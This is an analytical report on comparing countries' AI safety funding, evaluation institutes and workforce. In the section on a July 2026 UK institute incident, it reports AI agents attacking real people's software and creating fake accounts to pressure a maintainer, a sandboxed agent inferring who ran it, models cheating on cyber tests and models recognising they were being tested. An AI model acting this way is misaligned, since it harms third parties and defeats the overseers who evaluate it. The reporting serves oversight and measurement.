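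As with company laboratories, where researchers work shows where the research capacity is, and the funder's country shows who sets the agenda and how exposed a group is to decisions made abroad. If an American foundation that funds a British group changed its priorities, the group could lose its funding, whatever the British government thought of the research. Equal spending also doesn't mean equal effort, because a grant that pays for one researcher in San Francisco might pay for two in Warsaw.

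### What acknowledgements reveal

Researchers usually thank their funders in their papers, so an analyst can trace philanthropic money without access to the funders' accounts. In the conference tracker, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, the American funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The next most credited philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

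The gap is so wide that missed credits could hardly change who comes first. It suggests that philanthropic support for safety research at these conferences depends heavily on one organisation, so that an American lead in philanthropy rests on that donor's decisions. But 120 papers is only about 5% of the tracker's total, and many of the others probably relied on ordinary university budgets and national science agencies.

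A funding credit in a paper doesn't show the size of the grant. A funder that paid a travel bill gets the same credit as one that paid three salaries for two years. Funders that spend on policy work, training or new organisations will also rank lower than their budgets would suggest, because little of that spending leads to papers at machine learning conferences. If a foundation supports a fellowship and a fellow thanks only the fellowship, the foundation gets no credit.

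The change of name creates a smaller problem for later counts. Papers from 2026 onwards may list Coefficient Giving in their acknowledgements, so a search for only the old name would show a fall in support that never happened. The analyst should search for both names and count papers that mention both only once.

Acknowledgements would be more useful for comparing countries if an analyst matched each credit to the authors' affiliations, which would show how many of the 120 papers came from groups outside the United States. The tracker's makers have published their data and code, so most of the work is already done.

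### What companies spend on safety

The largest gap in the funding data is AI companies' internal spending on safety, which nobody outside the companies knows. Their most visible safety funding is the money they give away, such as OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project. They rarely disclose what they pay their own safety staff or how much computing power those staff use.

General investment data don't separate out safety. ETO's figures cover only privately held AI companies, so they exclude investment in large public companies such as Google's parent.

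A rough estimate of a company's safety spending could start with staff. Suppose a company has 100 people working on safety, each costing $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, for a total of $50 million. If the company also spends $5 billion a year on computing and its safety teams use 1% of it, the total doubles to $100 million. If the analyst also counts training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests as safety work, and this raises the safety share of computing to 10%, the total becomes $550 million. These numbers are invented, but analysts face the same problem with real ones. Alignment training makes a model both safer and a better product, and there is no accounting rule for dividing the cost.

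Even the lowest of those estimates would put one company's annual spending above the total funding of the Alignment Project. Leaving companies out probably understates US funding most, because the United States has several of the largest developers. It also understates British funding if the analyst counts by place of work, because Google DeepMind is based there. The effect on China is harder to guess because its companies publish little about their safety teams.

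Companies could close much of the gap by reporting three numbers each year for every country where they operate: full-time equivalent safety staff, the computing power those staff used, and grants to outside researchers. Each number would need a written definition of safety work, with alignment training listed separately. Until companies publish such figures, analysts should leave internal spending blank in country tables rather than enter zero, because a zero would make the countries with the biggest AI companies appear to spend the least.

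## Assessing a country's capacity to evaluate AI models

A government can fund a lot of safety research and still be unable to test a new AI model before its public release. Comparisons of testing capacity usually start by counting AI safety institutes, which is quick, but the published lists disagree about which countries have one.

### Why lists of institutes conflict

Stanford HAI's 2026 *AI Index* counts five fully operational institutes, in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel. It also reports that India and France have launched institutes and that Canada, South Korea, Germany and Brazil are still developing theirs. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, published a year earlier by Zeng's group, lists institutions in nine countries, including a Canadian institute dating from 12 November 2024 and a South Korean one from 27 November. Counting only the operational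 and launched institutes in the *AI Index*, 11 countries have an institute on at least one list, and only five have one on both: the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and France.

Stanford HAI's data come from a 2025 survey by the non-profit All Tech Is Human and seem to be out of date on Canada and South Korea. Both countries belong to the international network of institutes, and the Canadian institute has since published advice for evaluators. Australia's entry is also out of date. Stanford HAI lists it as a network member with no institute of its own, but Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced on its blog in May 2026 that it was partnering with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

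Zeng's group overcounts in other cases. It lists Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, citing a government notice about new tools against cybercrime, so the unit probably uses AI for police work rather than testing AI models. Britain and the United States get two entries each because the group also counts a British laboratory for AI security research and a consortium attached to the American institute.

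Analysts disagree on which French body to count. Stanford HAI names Current AI, while Zeng's group names an evaluation centre that the research institute Inria and the testing laboratory LNE agreed to set up. The network's French member is a third body, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA).

Institutes' start dates are just as hard to establish. UK AISI announced a partnership with the Canadian institute in May 2024, six months before Zeng's group says the Canadian institute was created. An analyst could date an institute from its announcement, its legal founding or its first hire. The date of its first published test is probably the most useful, but it is also the hardest to find.

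Changing and shared names also cause errors. The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to its page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses it. Canada's institute also uses the initials CAISI, so a search for them returns results for both countries. Below, "the American centre" means the American body under any of its names.

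Even a perfect list of evaluation organizations would count a team of a hundred engineers the same as an office of two civil servants.

### Seven things to measure

A functional assessment ignores what a body calls itself and records what it could do if a developer handed it a new model tomorrow.

| Function | What to record | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Full-time equivalent staff who design and run tests | The body's own pages, annual reports |
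| Budget | Spending in one financial year | Budget documents, parliamentary hearings |
| Computing power | Chip-hours used for evaluations | Government computing plans; rarely published |
| Access before release | Which models, for how long, with safeguards on or off | Agreements with developers, system cards |
| Legal power | Whether the law lets the body demand a model | Statutes, executive orders |
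| Published evaluations | The number, and how much detail each one gives | The body's website, developers' system cards |
| Reuse | Other bodies' use of its tools and guidance | Code repositories, other institutes' documents |

Adding up the published figures for UK AISI's funding can count the same money twice. The institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog*, an opinion article, mentions both that figure and £240 million that the institute received in 2025. The larger sum would cover about three and a half years at £66 million, so it is probably a settlement for several years. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but gave no period for it. The same announcement includes £165 million for biosecurity, which doesn't go to the institute. Adding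 the £66 million, £240 million and £120 million gives £426 million, which isn't the institute's budget for any single year.

Estimates of the gap between American and British funding also differ because only one includes a government loan. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI news site Transformer, puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. It adds a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which raises the American total to about $15 million a year. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

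Computing power affects what a test can find, so it belongs in the assessment even though few bodies publish how much they have. Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 2% of its attempts. A team that can run 10 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, and a team that can run 200 has a 98% chance. The first team would probably report that the model can't do it. UK AISI found that raising the computing limits on AI agents changed both their measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seemed to improve. In MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute advises always reading an estimate of cyber risk alongside the computing budget behind it.

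The British institute has priority access to over £1.5 billion of national computing resources, but that figure is the value of machines that many researchers share, so it does not measure the institute's own computing power. The UK government has promised the institute dedicated access in a policy paper, without saying how much. Chip-hours used on evaluations in a year would be a much better measure.

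Published evaluations need reading as well as counting. The first best-practice guide from the institutes' international network, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), could serve as a marking scheme. It recommends that evaluators:

- define beforehand what a test is supposed to measure
- record every change they make to prompts while trying to get the model's best performance, a process called capability elicitation
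- compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers

An outsider can judge the work behind a published evaluation that covers these points, but not one that gives only a score. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, gives confidence intervals and describes its methods in appendices, so it should count for more than a short post with one chart.

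### The assessment applied

The first table covers resources and access. "Unknown" means that there is no confirmed public figure, and an analyst shouldn't treat it as zero.

| Body | Technical staff | Yearly budget | Computing power | Access before release | Legal power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 | £66 million, before the October 2026 increase | Priority access to national machines; amount unknown | Yes, voluntary | No |
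| American centre | Unknown | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Unknown | Yes, voluntary | No |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Institutes of Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Canada | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

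Britain and the United States account for nearly all the known figures, partly because they are open about money and staff. The table shows a large gap between the two, but it isn't evidence that the British institute is better resourced than, say, the Japanese one.

The staff gap is probably large too. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times the American centre's staff. If that compares technical staff, the centre has perhaps 30 to 40. The British institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, so a government can build a team of a hundred within about two years if it funds one. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a congressional committee that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. A bill before Congress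 would give the centre $20 million a year, though its sponsor thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

The European Union is the only one of these with a confirmed legal power to demand access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. That power would be of little use without enough engineers to test the models. The British institute has no such power, but it tests leading models before release because developers let it.

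Governments can lose access to models when developers provide it voluntarily. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the federal government models for "up to" 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, as CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports. The order also rules out mandatory licensing. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished in September. In Britain, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have agreements that commit them to work with the UK AISI, according to a UK AISI review of 2025, and Microsoft formed a partnership with it in May 2026. In October the British government was examining stronger legal protections against AI risks, as WAM's *Britain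 steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports, but it is unclear whether these will include a right to demand models.

The second table covers what each body has published and what others use.

| Body | Published evaluations | Tools and guidance available to others |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Six reports on named models since 2024, three of them joint with the American centre; one report on trends over two years of tests | Inspect, a testing framework, and several smaller tools |
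| American centre | In 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 with Britain | NIST's guidance on automated evaluations |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | The EU's code of practice, which sets standards for developers' tests |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Unknown | Unknown |
| CAICT | A safety benchmark, updated since April 2024 | Unknown |
| Shanghai AI Lab | A 2025 report on seven kinds of serious risk | OpenCompass, a testing platform |
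| Singapore | Unknown | Moonshot, a testing toolkit; advice on testing whole systems |
| Japan | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown |
| Canada | Unknown | Advice on what evaluators should disclose |

The six British reports are the posts on the institute's blog whose titles name the model tested: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. The institute has done far more testing than these posts cover. It began evaluating models in November 2023 but did not publish an analysis of the overall results until December 2025, in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. None of the six posts dates from 2025, although the institute was testing models throughout the year. A count of reports therefore reflects the institute's decisions about what to publicize at least as much as the amount of testing it does.

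As with international papers, credit for the three joint reports depends on the counting method. Under whole counting, Britain has six reports and the American centre gets full credit for the three joint ones. Fractional counting splits each joint report between the two countries, which reduces Britain's total to four and a half.

System cards are a good check on both countries' claims of access, because the developers write them. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American centre. The centre may have found some and kept them confidential, since the executive order puts all federal testing under nondisclosure rules. But judging only by public documents, Britain tests American models more thoroughly than the United States does.

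It is unclear how much the American centre still publishes. In June 2026, officials told it to stop releasing its model assessments while the government put the executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 still came out on 17 July (NIST, 2026), and a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 followed within days. In November, Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists a draft guide from the centre on measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks, open for comment until February 2027. The halt seems to cover assessments of particular models but not general guidance.

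The American centre's three public assessments from 2026 are all of Chinese models, which fits its remit to assess adversaries' AI systems. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were already available with downloadable weights, so the centre didn't need permission to test them. Assessments of open models are therefore evidence of skill, but not of access to models before release.

The American centre also shows that a competent tester can have little influence. Transformer says it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Yet when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its results apparently had little effect on the decision. White House officials removed its new director in April after four days, and his replacement left within months. A table of staff and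 budgets would omit all this, so it needs a written note on who receives the test results and whether anyone has acted on them.

Adding together the staff of the China AI Safety and Development Association, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab would count some people twice, because the association links existing institutions, including the other two. Zeng's group lists only the association for China, under an earlier name, the China AI Development and Safety Network. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, automated AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems, a range close to the British institute's. The main gap in the evidence is whether any of the three Chinese bodies, or another state office, sees a Chinese company's model before release.

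Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at a university, but Moonshot comes from a separate foundation and the government's starter kit for testing applications comes from a regulator. A table of countries should include both, although a table of institutes would omit them.

Reuse of their work is one of the few measures on which small bodies can compete. The network's guide names only two testing packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and builds on NIST's guidance. An analyst could also count how many published evaluations worldwide used each package. Download counts are less reliable, because one automated system can download a package thousands of times.

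### Why independent evaluators change the count

Much of the world's testing happens outside government. METR, an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced models, evaluates systems and safety claims for several developers. American capacity looks tiny if such groups are left out, since only the federal centre's $10 million is counted, but including them without comment overstates what the American government can do, because it can't order a non-profit to test a model or hand over its findings.

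The Associated Press points out that AI companies promote the work of outside evaluators but can limit their access and do without their evaluations. Two members of the House of Representatives drafted a bill that would make the American centre license independent auditors and require the largest developers to hire one, though not to follow its advice. The bill had not been introduced by July 2026.

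An evaluator's access to information also limits what it can conclude. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

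METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Two equally skilled groups could therefore reach different conclusions about the same company if only one had the confidential material, and a table that lists both as "has evaluated Anthropic" would not show why.

For this reason "access" should be several entries. An evaluator may have:

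- the public product or downloadable weights
- the model before release
- the model with its safeguards switched off
- confidential safety documents and the staff who wrote them
- records of how the developer uses and monitors the model internally

The kinds of access evaluators have to AI models can't be ranked on a single scale. A government institute might test a model without safeguards for weeks without seeing the developer's monitoring records, while a non-profit might read confidential documents without running the model. Direct testing is better evidence of what a model can do, while internal records are better evidence of whether the company would notice if it misbehaved.

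A country comparison should give independent evaluators their own row, listing their location, technical staff, funders and the kinds of access they have had. The row should also note when a developer pays for an evaluation. If an evaluator has offices in two countries, the comparison should divide its staff between them, as it would for a company laboratory.

### What the July 2026 incident reveals about British capacity

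The British institute scores well on most of the seven measures, but it also had a serious testing failure. During a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026, AI agents took what UK AISI describes as sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and changed its testing procedures.

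Its follow-up post in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute reports no resulting harm. According to Anthropic's assessment, the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

Part of this is evidence of the institute's skill. It identified the behaviour itself, published it, and replayed the scenario under different conditions. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. By the end of September the institute had also found in simulations that another developer's model, GPT-6 Astra, attacked software projects more often than earlier OpenAI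 models did. Few other bodies could have turned an accident into a working test in two months, and none could have done it without access to the models.

The failure of containment is evidence of weakness. "Sustained" suggests that the agents acted for some time before anyone stopped them. The institute had also had a warning in April, when it put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and found that, despite countermeasures, the agent could identify the organisation by name, infer who was operating it and reconstruct some of the institute's research history. On 1 October, two months after disclosing the incident, the institute described its security changes and said that work remained.

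None of the seven measures covers the security of the testing environment, and after this incident it should probably be an eighth. An analyst could record whether a body publishes its containment rules, whether outsiders have checked them, and whether it discloses accidents. Counting accidents would be misleading, because a country with none may not be doing realistic testing. A body that runs only multiple-choice tests, for example, will never have an agent attack a third party's software. The British institute had its accident while doing some of the most realistic testing that any government has publicly described.

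The incident also gives reason to doubt results that nobody has questioned. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut may score above its real ability, and one that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. In the October replays, newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, so their better record is hard to interpret. Bodies that have published less about their own tests may have the same problem without knowing it.

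### Relying on other countries' tests

Stanford HAI calls membership of the AI safety institutes' network a practical entry point for countries that can't afford a full institute. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members in July 2026 as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

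Membership of the international network of AI safety institutes is a poor measure of capacity. Kenya is a member, though it has no formal institute on Stanford HAI's list, and France belongs both in its own right and through the European Union. China, India and Israel aren't members, though each appears on at least one list of institutes.

The case for relying on other countries' evaluations is fairly strong. An AI model is the same file in every country, so if the British institute has measured how well it can write malware, a second country gains little by repeating the whole test. The testing tools are free, but access to unreleased models is harder to get, and a small country probably couldn't negotiate it anyway. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network should concentrate on work where its members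 can achieve more together than separately, such as agreeing on standards for developers' safety frameworks and deciding what information to share.

The international network of AI safety institutes has made slow progress. Before its first meeting, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) urged members to set out objectives, deliverables and timelines. The first best-practice guide arrived about 20 months after the network began. It covers automated testing of models on existing question sets, but leaves out the tests that matter most for serious risks: tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Members plan to look at agents next.

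A country that relies on another's test results also sees only what the testing country is willing to share. One that relied on published American assessments of new models would have had hardly any since July 2026. The Canadian institute advises openness about methods but also "selective disclosure", which means withholding dangerous details such as test questions on chemical weapons. That is sensible, but the relying country then has to trust a score it can't check.

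Some test results don't carry over to other languages or settings. Stanford HAI reports that the model Llama 3.3 scored 87% on a reasoning test in standard Slovenian and 53.6% on the same test in the Cerkno dialect. The test measured ability, not safety, but safeguards that developers tested mostly in English could plausibly weaken in the same way. The Singaporean institute says in its paper for the network that evaluators need to test whole products in realistic conditions, since a bank's chatbot includes instructions, data and filters as well as a model. A British or American test of a model would therefore not cover a chatbot that a Kenyan bank built on it.

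A small country is probably best served by a small team that reads foreign results critically, reruns a sample of them with Inspect or Moonshot, and works mostly on local languages and products. This fits INESIA's advice for evaluators with limited resources, which is to start from the decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then run light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

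The table should list separately the tests a country ran itself, the foreign tests it has checked, and the foreign tests it has taken on trust. This separation matters most when several countries trust the same source. If five governments rely on one British evaluation and a model hid its abilities during that test, all five will be wrong about it, even though the table appears to show five countries with information about the model.

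## Counting people who work on AI safety

Government testing bodies employ a small part of the AI safety workforce. Most of the rest work at companies, universities and non-profits, and no country keeps a register of them. Analysts have estimated the number of safety workers from lists of organisations, and have counted AI researchers in general from conference papers and online professional profiles.

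### The main headcount

The most detailed estimate is Stephen McAleese's September 2025 post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Four people who each spend a quarter of their time on safety count as one FTE.

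He listed every safety organisation he could find, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and recent research, and then made what he describes as an intuitive guess at how many people there work on AI safety. The largest entries on the technical list are the UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research hackathons (30). The list is public, so readers can change any guess they disagree with and recalculate the total.

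The technical field probably didn't double in three years, though. McAleese compares a long list from 2025 with a shorter one from 2022, which exaggerates growth. His new list assigns each organisation its present size in every year since it was founded, and adding up the entries for 2022 gives 386 FTEs, or growth of 56%. That is too low, because Anthropic and others were smaller then, so the true figure is probably between 56% and 100%. The non-technical figures are harder to believe. At McAleese's own fitted growth rate of about 30% a year, 100 FTEs would become 220 in three years, so more than half of the increase to 500 must come from better coverage or looser counting.

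Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. An April 2026 review of hiring in the field lists a reliable current headcount as still missing. Extending McAleese's 21% growth rate for technical FTEs gives about 730 by September 2026, but this projection is based on a guess.

### What the headcount misses

Several readers thought the figures for the largest laboratories were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability and might have missed many staff who sometimes work on safety.

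A later count was far higher. For *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column republished by Mint, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff. It found 373 among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese lists 85 technical FTEs at the first three and has no entry for xAI. For Anthropic alone, Glass.ai found 119 people, while McAleese lists 40.

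Glass.ai used a much wider definition, which included people who keep AI systems secure or stop them from harming users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty schemes, which reward people for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the figures too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams. That may be true, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell which employees to count as safety staff.

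Another reader noticed that McAleese always revised his figures for past years upward. In 2022 he thought that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but his newer figure for that year is over 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who were already in the field, he is probably undercounting today by 50% to 100%, which would put the 2025 total between 900 and 1,200. McAleese attributed the revisions to his longer list and to the rule about organisations' sizes. The rule can explain the change for 2016, but it doesn't affect 2025, and his count for that year was still 25% above his older model's prediction. Some undercounting therefore seems likely, though the reader's range is a rough guess too.

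McAleese also accepted a more basic criticism, that he had used the number of people at safety organisations as a proxy for the number of people working on safety. This method misses a professor who spends half the week on alignment but runs a general machine learning group. It can also overcount. He gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, 25 non-technical FTEs, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

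### Why the list cannot rank countries

McAleese compiled his list to measure the growth of the field, and it doesn't record countries. An analyst could easily add them, but the result would badly undercount China. The only Chinese group on the technical list is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 FTEs (1.7%), whereas Chinese organisations contribute to 12% of the safety articles in ETO's data.

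The share is very sensitive to missing groups. Concordia AI, for example, names 11 Chinese research groups. The table shows the share if each of these groups has 10 FTEs, and the share if Glass.ai's figure of 373 replaces McAleese's 85 for the large laboratories. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because nobody has measured the size of the Chinese groups.

| Assumption | Chinese FTEs | World total | China's share |
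|---|---|---|---|
| Technical list as published | 10 | 604 | 1.7% |
| 11 Chinese groups of 10 FTEs | 110 | 704 | 15.6% |
| Glass.ai's figure for the laboratories | 10 | 892 | 1.1% |
| Both changes | 110 | 992 | 11.1% |

China's share varies fourteenfold between the lowest row and the highest, and none of the four assumptions is absurd. If the 11 groups averaged five FTEs each, the share would be 8.5%. Minor errors in the list also matter when a country's entry is this small. A reader found that McAleese had listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and the corrected list has it once with 30. The correction removed 20 FTEs, twice China's total on the list.

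The non-technical list has four organisations that work mainly in or on China: the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence (12 FTEs), the China AI Safety and Development Association (10), Concordia AI (8) and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (5). They account for about 7% of the list's FTEs, four times China's share of the technical list. The difference is more likely to come from language than from China being much stronger in policy than in engineering. Policy organisations probably keep English websites because they want to talk to foreigners, while a university laboratory in Hangzhou has no reason to describe itself in English as an AI safety group. One of McAleese's readers suggested Chinese research institutes as the best place to look for people missing from the count.

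The list also miscounts staff in countries that it covers well. It gives the UK AI Security Institute 50 technical FTEs, about half the technical staff that the institute reports. It includes the American centre only among non-technical organisations, with 10 FTEs, although the centre's staff test AI models.

### Trackers of general AI talent

Data on AI researchers as a whole are much better than data on safety researchers, but they may be a poor guide to safety work. Three trackers of AI researchers are quoted most often.

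| | MacroPolo | Interface | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Authors at one leading conference, NeurIPS | 1.6 million people with online professional profiles | Authors and inventors found through papers, datasets and models |
| Latest data | 2022 | September 2025 | 2025 |
| What it records about place | Country of first degree and country of work | Country of degree and country of work | Country of work and moves between countries |
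| China as a place of work | Included | Missing | Missing |
| Category closest to safety | None | None | Security, privacy and cryptography |

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the think tank MacroPolo, covers the 2,671 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2022. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, so MacroPolo treats the papers' authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. More of these researchers worked in the United States than in any other country, but 47% had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019.

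MacroPolo's sample contains very few safety researchers. According to the conference tracker described earlier, about 1% of the papers accepted at the three largest machine learning conferences in 2022 were about safety. At that rate, about 27 of MacroPolo's 2,671 papers would be about safety. The method would still work well for safety, because anyone can apply it to the people who wrote safety papers in a recent year.

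*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, uses records of 616 million workers that the firm Revelio Labs collects from public professional profiles and job advertisements. A language model sorted the 1.6 million AI professionals among them into three tiers: people who know about AI but don't build it, software and data professionals, and AI researchers and engineers. When Interface tested the sorting on 100 profiles, it was 80% accurate. That is tolerable for large groups but far too low for finding safety specialists, because false matches far outnumber true ones in a rare category, as they do with papers. A classifier that recognised all of McAleese's 1,100 safety FTEs and wrongly labelled only 1% of the other AI professionals would still return about 16,000 people who don't work on safety.

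Interface has no good data on China, because few people there use the platforms behind the dataset. The share of Chinese-trained people in the American AI workforce fell from 10.6% to 7.7% between April 2024 and September 2025, and it also fell in every other major destination. Interface thinks that many are going home, but the dataset cannot show how many, because people who return to China probably disappear from it.

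Stanford HAI uses Zeki's data to measure net migration, the number of AI authors and inventors who move to a country minus the number who leave. For the United States, this fell from a monthly average of about 325 people in 2022 to 26 in 2025. The United Kingdom gained about 5 a month in 2025, Canada lost 7 and India lost 17. At 26 a month, the United States gains 312 people a year, compared with the 220,520 it already has, so it has almost stopped gaining from migration but isn't yet losing its lead. Saudi Arabia has the highest share of people specialising in security, privacy and cryptography, at 15%, but this category can include work unrelated to AI safety, such as protecting bank transfers.

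Such trackers also disagree about general AI talent. Zeki puts the United States far ahead of India, while Interface finds only a narrow US lead. Interface counts 694 AI professionals per 100,000 inhabitants in Singapore, and Zeki about 110. Interface's total includes software developers and people who merely know about AI, which favours India because of its large IT industry, whereas Zeki looks for people who have published or released something. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that also runs ETO, notes that measures of the AI workforce often combine jobs needing quite different skills.

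Job advertisements have the same weakness. Exame's *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026) reports LinkedIn's finding that AI safety vacancies rose by 91% in a year. These vacancies cover technical, operational and policy jobs, including testing whether a company's chatbot leaks confidential information. Vacancies also measure demand, so if employers can't find suitable people, vacancies can rise quickly while the number of people working in AI safety barely changes.

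### Where a person counts

Assigning a person to a country is harder than assigning a paper, because a paper lists its authors' workplaces, while a person may have ties to several countries. A Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from Beijing and a doctorate from California, who works in London for an American-owned company, could be counted under China, the United States or the United Kingdom.

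| Rule | Country credited |
|---|---|
| Nationality | China |
| Place of first degree | China |
| Place of doctorate | United States |
| Place of work | United Kingdom |
| Employer's ownership | United States |

The rules give the same result for anyone who works in their home country, as most leading researchers do. MacroPolo found that 42% of them worked abroad in 2022, down from 55% in 2019. But those who work abroad are concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States, so the choice of rule can still decide which country ranks first.

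Place of work is the best main measure for comparing countries' safety research because it shows where the expertise is now, but it is also the least stable. Interface reports that foreigners make up 67% of top AI researchers at American institutions, and that in September 2025 the American government announced an extra $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which many foreign technical staff use. A lead that depends on immigration can shrink within a few years without any change in how well a country trains its own students.

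Place of study is more useful to a ministry that wants to know whether its universities produce safety researchers. Analysts also use the country of the first degree to estimate where people come from, since only about 8% of bachelor's students in rich countries study abroad. This works well for India (under 0.5% foreign students) and the United States (4%), but less well for the United Kingdom (18%) and for Australia and New Zealand (up to 28%). A count by first degree would therefore overstate how many researchers come from Britain and Australia. The country of the doctorate instead indicates where many safety researchers learned their subject.

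Nationality matters mostly for government work. Some public posts require citizenship or a security clearance, so a country with 500 safety researchers might have only 200 whom its testing body could hire. Papers and professional profiles seldom record citizenship, and guessing it from names would be worse than leaving it out, because families in California and Chengdu may share a surname. Totals from employers would be a better source.

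### New people and the shortage of experienced ones

A headcount measures only the current workforce, and a country that trains many newcomers may have a larger workforce in a few years. Most newcomers to technical safety research enter the field through fellowships such as MATS. According to the April 2026 review of hiring, 2,000 to 2,500 people were likely to finish research fellowships during the year, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Several hundred more were likely to finish fellowships in policy and governance.

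The number of graduates is three to four times McAleese's whole technical headcount, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. At 21% growth, the organisations on his list would add about 130 technical FTEs a year. Either most graduates don't get jobs at those organisations or the list misses many jobs, and probably both. Some graduates are also counted more than once. In an analysis of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship.

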